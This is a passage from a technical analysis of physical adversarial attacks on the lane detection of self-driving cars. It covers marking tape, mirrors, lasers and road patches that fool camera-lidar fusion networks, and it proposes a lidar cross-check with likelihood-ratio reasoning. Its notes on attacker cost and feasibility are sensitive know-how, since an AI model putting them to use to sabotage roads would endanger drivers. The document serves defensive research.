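| Flat mirror sheet | A hole in the road surface | Little | Only while laying it | Damage, rain and an unusual appearance |
| Upright mirror | A hidden or phantom object | Approximate position of the sensor | Only while setting it up, unless the mirror must move | A solid object near the road |
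| Laser removal | A large area without usable points | Scan timing, if the sensor uses fingerprinting | Equipment must stay in view of the car | The equipment and an obvious sensor failure |
| Laser injection | False points | Exact scan pattern and timing | Equipment must stay in view of the car | The equipment |

The laser attacks add by far the most work for an attacker. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues needed an infrared camera to track the car, a motorised aiming system and a purpose-built laser. The mirrors that Yahia and colleagues used cost about $60 and needed no electronics, but they had to stand where passers-by could notice them.

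Tape is cheap, and laying it doesn't require the knowledge of the car and its software that the Dirty Road Patch did. At Indiana's prices, 36 metres of permanent tape would cost about $670 including the groove, and the same length of white paint about $32. Adding a lidar to the car hardly raises the cost for an attacker who already plans to paint a false line.

Lidar is a bigger obstacle to an attacker who wants to deceive the camera with a faint pattern. To make the lidar data match, the attacker would also need to put bright material along the false lane, where drivers and road crews would normally notice it. A plain false line was less effective than the faint patch against the 2019 version of OpenPilot, though the gap may differ in current cars.

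A material that is bright to lidar but dark to people, like the very black markings in the patent, could weaken this protection if an attacker combined it with a faint pattern for the camera. But without beads, the line would look dimmer to the lidar at shallow angles, so the lidar might detect it only when the car was close.

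## Joint networks, separate cross-checks and the value of a disagreement

The protection a lidar gives depends on how the car's software uses the lidar data. A joint network combines camera and lidar data and outputs a single set of lanes. A cross-check finds the lanes separately with each sensor and compares the results. Joint networks locate lanes more accurately than a camera alone, but their output doesn't show whether the data from the two sensors agreed, so a car that relies on a joint network may never detect that its camera has been fooled.

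### Three joint lane networks

Several research groups have tested joint networks on OpenLane, a dataset of about 200,000 frames built on the Waymo Open Dataset. A detected line counts as correct if at least 75% of its points lie within a set distance of the labelled line, usually 1.5 metres. Luo, Cui and Li (2024) consider 1.5 metres too lenient for safe driving and also report scores at 0.5 metres in *DV-3DLane*.

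Their network first converts the image and the lidar points separately into features, numbers that describe small parts of the input. It then projects the lidar points onto the image and exchanges features between each point and the pixel where it lands, so the camera view and the bird's-eye view each contain information from both sensors. The network proposes lines in each view, merges proposals for the same line, and refines the result with features from both views.

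The network in *Anchor3DLane++* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) first derives 30 straight candidate lines in three dimensions from the camera image. It joins the image and lidar features at 20 points along each candidate into one list, which it uses to calculate whether the candidate is a lane line and how to adjust its position and shape. It makes this adjustment four times.

*GLane3D* (Öztürk, Kalfaoğlu and Kilinc, 2025) combines the sensors more simply. Its network projects image features onto a top-down grid and combines them with lidar features. It then detects points on the lane lines and links these points into lines.

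The table gives F1 scores with and without lidar. Luo and colleagues report no camera-only score for their own network at 1.5 metres, and Huang and colleagues use only the 1.5-metre limit.

| Network | 1.5 m, camera | 1.5 m, camera and lidar | 0.5 m, camera | 0.5 m, camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DV-3DLane, base version | – | 65.4% | 52.9% | 63.5% |
| Anchor3DLane++, small version | 57.9% | 59.8% | – | – |
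| Anchor3DLane++, large version | 62.4% | 62.9% | – | – |
| GLane3D | 63.9% | 66.6% | 57.9% | 65.6% |

*DV-3DLane* reports a gain of 11.2 points in its abstract, but this compares its largest version with LATR, a different network that uses only a camera. The base version gains 10.6 points over its own camera branch. Some of this gain comes from using two views, because the camera branch reaches 54.3% when it also has both. Lidar accounts for the remaining gain of about 9 points.

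A better image network can also make up part of the difference. The largest camera-only version of GLane3D scores 66.0% at 1.5 metres, almost as much as the lidar version in the table. At 0.5 metres it scores 61.1%, 4.5 points behind the lidar version.

### Do the gains come from road shape or from paint?

Most of the improvement seems to come from better positions. When the limit tightens from 1.5 to 0.5 metres, GLane3D loses 6.0 points without lidar and only 1.0 with it. Evidently, many lines detected from the camera alone were slightly out of place, and adding lidar corrected this. Within 40 metres, it reduced the average sideways error on correctly detected lines from 19 to 10 centimetres.

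A lidar measures the distance that a single camera has to estimate from the appearance of the road, so adding one should help most on hills. As expected, lidar improved the mid-sized Anchor3DLane++ from 49.9% to 55.5% on slopes, compared with 59.4% to 61.4% over all scenes. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lidar's precise depth measurements.

Road shape probably doesn't explain all of the lidar branch's performance in DV-3DLane. The branch scored 54.1% by itself at 0.5 metres, slightly more than the camera branch. Shape reveals kerbs and road edges, but the paint between lanes is practically flat. The lidar branch also identified the line type correctly in 84.4% of its matched detections, against 90.3% for the camera branch. Intensity would help tell a dashed line from a solid one, although a network could often predict the type from the line's position on the road.

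These comparisons include or remove all the lidar data, so they can't separate the effect of intensity from that of distance. As with the lidar-only networks, a more informative test would dim the returns from one painted line without changing the shape of the road. Until someone runs that test, a high OpenLane score is good evidence that lidar improves lane positions but weak evidence that the network uses intensity to detect paint.

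### Fooling a joint network through the camera alone

Adding lidar might still seem to make a network harder to deceive, because an attacker who changes only the camera image leaves half of the input intact. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, tested this on networks that detect vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. They explain why the attack can work with a simplified network. Suppose that it combines an image feature $a$ and a lidar feature $b$ into

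$$c = w_a a + w_b b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are weights set during training. If a pattern on the road changes the image feature by $\Delta$, the result becomes

$$c' = c + w_a\Delta.$$

The lidar feature is still correct, but the combined feature is wrong, and every later step uses the combined feature. The sum does not show that the sensors disagreed.

Cheng and colleagues attacked six joint detectors and one camera-only detector, BEVFormer, on drives from nuScenes. They had full knowledge of each network. One attack placed a patch of 2 by 2.5 metres on the road, 7 metres ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light. They designed this patch on half of the recording and tested it on the other half. The other attack put a patch about a metre square on the back of a vehicle ahead. They added both patches digitally and left the lidar data unchanged.

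The table shows the effect of the road patch on mean average precision, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 averaged over object types. For the patch on the vehicle, it shows the network's average confidence that the vehicle is there.

| Detector | Precision, no patch | Precision, patch on road | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
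| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The patch on the vehicle worked against every detector. The six joint networks' average confidence fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 that the researchers required for a detection, even though the lidar was still measuring a solid vehicle.

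The road patch harmed only the two BEVFusion networks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the part of the network that processes the image. BEVFusion uses a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, while most of the others use ResNet, which mainly combines neighbouring pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its weak spots shifted towards the objects. BEVFormer withstood the road patch without lidar, so the design of the image network mattered more here than having a second sensor.

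Adding a camera can make a lidar system less secure. In ordinary tests on nuScenes, BEVFusion-PKU scored 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with both sensors. The camera raised the score by 0.03, but it also let the attacker remove more than half of the network's precision in the traffic-light scene. The attack would not have affected a lidar-only detector, because the lidar data never changed.

The physical evidence is more limited. Cheng and colleagues printed the road patch, used a phone to photograph three volunteers near it, and replaced the front camera images in 30 recorded frames with the photographs. Average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217, but the lidar data came from the original recording, so no lidar had scanned the printed patch. In a separate digital test with a larger patch, the attack worked well at 7 to 9 metres but had almost no effect at 10.

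Later studies suggest that the problem is wider than one set of networks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that combine a camera with radar. Blur and lens distortion in the camera images substantially reduced performance, even though the disturbances were not tailored to each network. They attribute the drop to the networks' heavy reliance on dense image features. Attackers may not need full knowledge of a network, since *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes deceptive objects designed using only the confidence scores that detectors output.

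*BadFusion* (2024) covers a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with a network's training so that a particular image pattern triggers an error. Ordinary patterns often failed against joint networks that use image features only where a lidar point lands, because too little of the pattern survived, but a denser pattern succeeded. Combining the sensors can therefore obstruct an attack designed for a camera alone, although an attacker can adapt.

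### What the object attacks imply for lanes

None of these four studies tested lane networks, but their results apply in principle because the three lane networks also mix image and lidar features before predicting where the lines are. In Anchor3DLane++, the image even determines where the first candidate lines lie.

Lane networks may be more vulnerable than object detectors to a patch on the road. Most of the object detectors could ignore such a patch because the road is background to them, but a lane network has to interpret the road surface. For a lane network, a road patch is therefore more like the patch on the vehicle, which defeated all six joint detectors. The camera also seems to matter more for lanes. In DV-3DLane, camera alone and lidar alone scored almost the same, whereas BEVFusion-PKU, an object detector, scored nearly three times as high with lidar alone as with its camera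 alone.

There are also reasons to expect lane detection to be harder to attack than object detection. An attacker can hide an object just by lowering the network's confidence, but steering a car out of its lane requires a false line that stays where the attacker needs it over many frames. If real paint remains exposed, the lidar features may keep the detected line in the correct position.

The unchanged lidar data are a bigger limitation for lanes than for objects. A thin sheet on the road hardly alters a pedestrian's shape in lidar data, so reusing the old recording was reasonable for object detection. But a sheet over a lane line can hide the beads and change the intensity readings that show where the line is. A useful test would give a joint lane network images of the Dirty Road Patch with three versions of the lidar data, in which the true lines stay bright, disappear, or are replaced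 by faint printed copies. If the network moved the lines in all three cases, lidar would have given it little protection even when the evidence of the true lane was intact.

Adding attacked images to the training data could help, but Zhou and colleagues note that networks trained this way can still fail against new attacks.

### How a cross-check would work

Some driving systems already process the sensors separately. Cheng and colleagues name Baidu Apollo and Autoware, which detect objects with each sensor and then merge the results. An attack on the camera therefore leaves the lidar's result intact. A cross-check also has to keep and report any disagreement between the sensors. Merging alone does not ensure this, because the software may simply favour one sensor, as Apollo did by giving more weight to lidar.

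For lane lines, it could run as follows:

1. One program finds lines in the camera image and another finds lines in the lidar data. The lidar program doesn't receive the camera's lines as a starting point, and it records how many measured bright returns support each of its own.
2. The software corrects both results for the car's movement, so that they describe the same instant, and places them in the same bird's-eye view.
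3. At several distances $d$ ahead, it calculates the sideways difference $\Delta(d) = x_C(d) - x_L(d)$ between the camera's line and the nearest lidar line.
4. For each stretch of the camera's line, it reports "confirm", "contradict" or "no evidence".

The lidar confirms a line detected by the camera if enough bright returns lie within a set tolerance of it, such as the 0.2 metres used for Pandar128. It contradicts the line if it has clearly measured the same lane boundary in another place and found only ordinary asphalt where the camera detected it. In all other cases, the lidar provides no evidence.

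An extra line reported by the camera needs separate treatment. Suppose the camera reports two real lines and a false one between them. The lidar confirms the real lines but detects no paint at the third. This doesn't contradict the third line, because a worn marking between two fresh ones would give the same lidar result.

The software must not treat "no evidence" as "contradict", because lidar often misses worn or wet paint. If it did, a car would respond to rain as it would to an attack, and an attacker could stop traffic by laying a mirror sheet over a genuine line. The software should also record why the evidence is missing, since a wet road, a van in the way, too few scan lines and a hole in otherwise dense data call for different degrees of caution.

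The check would be weak if a Dirty Road Patch covered the real lines and its printed copies were dark to lidar. The result would then be "no evidence" along the whole patch, and the check would not contradict the camera's false path. It works much better if the real paint is exposed or the copies reflect laser light.

### Calibration and timing errors

A comparison of positions is only as accurate as the alignment between the sensors. If the camera's assumed direction is wrong by an angle $\varepsilon$, a line at distance $d$ appears to shift sideways by about $d\tan\varepsilon$. An error of half a degree shifts it 17 centimetres at 20 metres and 35 centimetres at 40. To keep the shift within 0.2 metres at 40 metres, the error in the sensors' relative direction must be less than 0.3 degrees, even if both sensors detect the line perfectly.

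Tilt causes a less obvious error. A camera 1.5 metres above the road sees a point 40 metres away only about 2 degrees below the horizon. If the car's nose drops by half a degree under braking and the software assumes a level car, it misjudges the distance and can place a line 1.8 metres to the side half a metre out of position. An unexpected slope has a similar effect. The software can reduce both errors by projecting the camera's line onto the road surface the lidar has measured. The line's estimated position then depends on lidar distances but not on lidar intensity, so the test for paint stays independent.

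Luo and colleagues measured how much misalignment harms a joint network. They rotated the assumed position of the sensors by 1 to 5 degrees and shifted it by up to a centimetre, with a probability of 70%. The network's F1 score fell from 63.5% to 32.4%, below the 52.9% that the camera branch achieved alone. After training with similar errors, the network scored 61.5% in the same test. This tolerance of misplaced data is useful for driving, but it may also make the network less sensitive to a disagreement caused by an attack.

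In a cross-check, the same misalignment would produce many false contradictions, which at least makes the fault visible. A calibration error rotates or shifts every line consistently and lasts for hours, while a patch takes effect within a second or two. Software can therefore estimate the constant part of the difference and subtract it, but it should do so slowly, because a fast correction would also remove the difference caused by an attack.

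Timing errors matter mainly when the car turns relative to its lane, because on a straight road or a steady bend a line keeps the same position relative to the car. A car has to turn at about 5 degrees a second to move 0.735 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds at 45 mph, as in a typical Dirty Road Patch attack. If the lidar data are a tenth of a second older than the image during that turn, the two views differ by half a degree, or 35 centimetres at 40 metres. Poor timing would therefore make the comparison most misleading during an attack, when the car most needs it to be reliable.

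### What a missing confirmation is worth

Suppose that, on a dry road, lidar confirms 90% of real lines and 5% of false ones. These figures are illustrative. If the camera reports a line and the lidar doesn't confirm it, the evidence favours a false line by

$$\frac{P(\text{no confirmation} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{no confirmation} \mid \text{real})} = \frac{1 - 0.05}{1 - 0.90} = 9.5.$$

This number, the likelihood ratio, shows how much an observation should change the odds.

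| Situation | Real lines confirmed | False lines confirmed | Likelihood ratio of a missing confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, good paint | 90% | 5% | 9.5 |
| Rain | 20% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Forged line in marking tape, dry road | 90% | 90% | 1 |

In rain, the lidar fails to confirm most lines, real or not, so a missing confirmation is almost no evidence about whether a line is real. Forging agreement between the camera and lidar, which brings the ratio down to 1, has also worked against object detectors. Guesmi and Shafique describe the frustum attack, which gets past existing lidar defences by keeping the false lidar points consistent with the camera image.

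Even a 90% confirmation rate is optimistic for roads with mixed paint. On the German motorway, 11 of 14 white markings (79%) had a dry lidar contrast above 1.5. If lidar confirmed only 79% of real lines, the ratio would fall from 9.5 to about 4.4.

The calculation so far puts every unconfirmed line into one group. The three-way report preserves more information, as another invented example for a dry road shows:

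| Lidar report | Share of real lines | Share of false lines | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 90% | 5% | 0.06 |
| No evidence | 9.5% | 35% | 3.7 |
| Contradict | 0.5% | 60% | 120 |

A contradiction is now strong evidence that a line is false, while "no evidence" is only a mild reason for suspicion. In rain, lidar might contradict just 10% of false lines because it rarely finds the true ones. If it still contradicted only 0.5% of real lines, a false line would be 20 times as likely to be contradicted as a real one, so contradictions would be less frequent but still worth attention.

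### Why most alarms would be false

A likelihood ratio has to be combined with the base rate, which is how common false lines are. Suppose an attacker has placed a false line on one in a million stretches of road. In a million checks, the lidar would fail to confirm about 100,000 real lines and, on average, 0.95 false ones. If the car raised an alarm for every failure to confirm, about one alarm in 105,000 would be due to an attack. If it raised an alarm only for contradictions, the share would rise to about one in 8,300.

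These rates would cause too many alarms for drivers. With one check every 50 metres, a 100-kilometre trip involves 2,000 checks. At a rate of 10%, missing confirmations would cause 200 alarms, or one every 500 metres. Contradictions at a rate of 0.5% would still cause ten. Limiting false contradictions to one every 10,000 kilometres would require a rate of one in 200,000 checks. The marking tests and lane benchmarks described earlier did not measure the false contradiction rate for any lidar.

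*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) reports measured rates for a different kind of check, a small network that checks each line a camera system has detected. The network straightens a strip of the image along the line and classifies the strip as real or fake. When the attacker altered the whole image slightly and also tried to deceive this second network, the network caught 90.2% of false lines and rejected 4.3% of real ones. The likelihood ratio is 21, better than in the lidar example, but a million checks of real lines would produce 43,000 false alarms.

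If the errors of this camera check and a lidar check were independent, a line that failed both would have a likelihood ratio of about 200 (21 times 9.5). But the camera check reuses the pixels that the attacker has altered, and it covered only digital attacks. A lidar check would also force the attacker to account for the reflectance of a real material.

Repeated lidar sweeps of the same line add little evidence, because a line that is worn in one sweep is still worn in the next. The software has to count these sweeps as largely the same piece of evidence. If it treated them as independent, seven missing confirmations, each with a ratio of 9.5, would be enough to outweigh odds of a million to one, and a lidar can complete seven sweeps in under half a second. Readings from a different stretch of road, another sensor or a map add more.

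Ordinary camera errors, such as mistaking a tar strip for a lane line, must be far more common than sabotage. If one camera line in a thousand were false for any reason, a lidar contradiction with a likelihood ratio of 120 would raise the chance that the line was false to about 11%. That is too low to justify an emergency manoeuvre but high enough to justify more cautious driving.

### Slow down, hand over or ignore

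Cheng and colleagues point out that detecting an inconsistency isn't enough to determine which sensor a car should rely on. Always following the lidar would be a mistake where temporary yellow lines override white ones, but the check would serve no purpose if the car always followed the camera.

Handing control to the driver takes time. Sato and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 50 metres. A lidar check that works 20 to 40 metres ahead gives only one or two seconds of warning at that speed. The car therefore needs a safe way to keep driving until the driver takes over.

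Gentle braking carries little risk but has little effect at first. Slowing by one metre per second every second brings a car from 45 mph to about 40 mph in two seconds. Hard braking would help more against a real attack, but with so many false alarms it would endanger the traffic behind.

When the camera and lidar disagree only slightly, the car may be able to drive where their two versions of the lane overlap instead of choosing between them. If the camera places a 3.6-metre lane half a metre to the right of where the lidar places it, the overlap is 3.1 metres wide. The RAV4 would fit with almost half a metre to spare on each side. This works until the two lanes differ by about 1.5 metres, or 0.57 metres on a narrow local road. Staying in the overlap gives the software time to gather more evidence and does little harm if the alarm is false.

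"No evidence" calls for a milder response. On a wet road, the car can keep using the camera, as cars without lidar do, but it shouldn't treat the lines as confirmed by a second sensor. If the lidar was confirming the lines well and then abruptly lost them on a dry road, the car could limit how sharply it steers away from the last confirmed lane. At 45 mph, a car crosses a 36-metre patch in less than two seconds, so on a straight road the earlier lines would remain a good guide across it. On a bend they soon become unreliable, and a limit that is too strict could itself take the car out of its lane.
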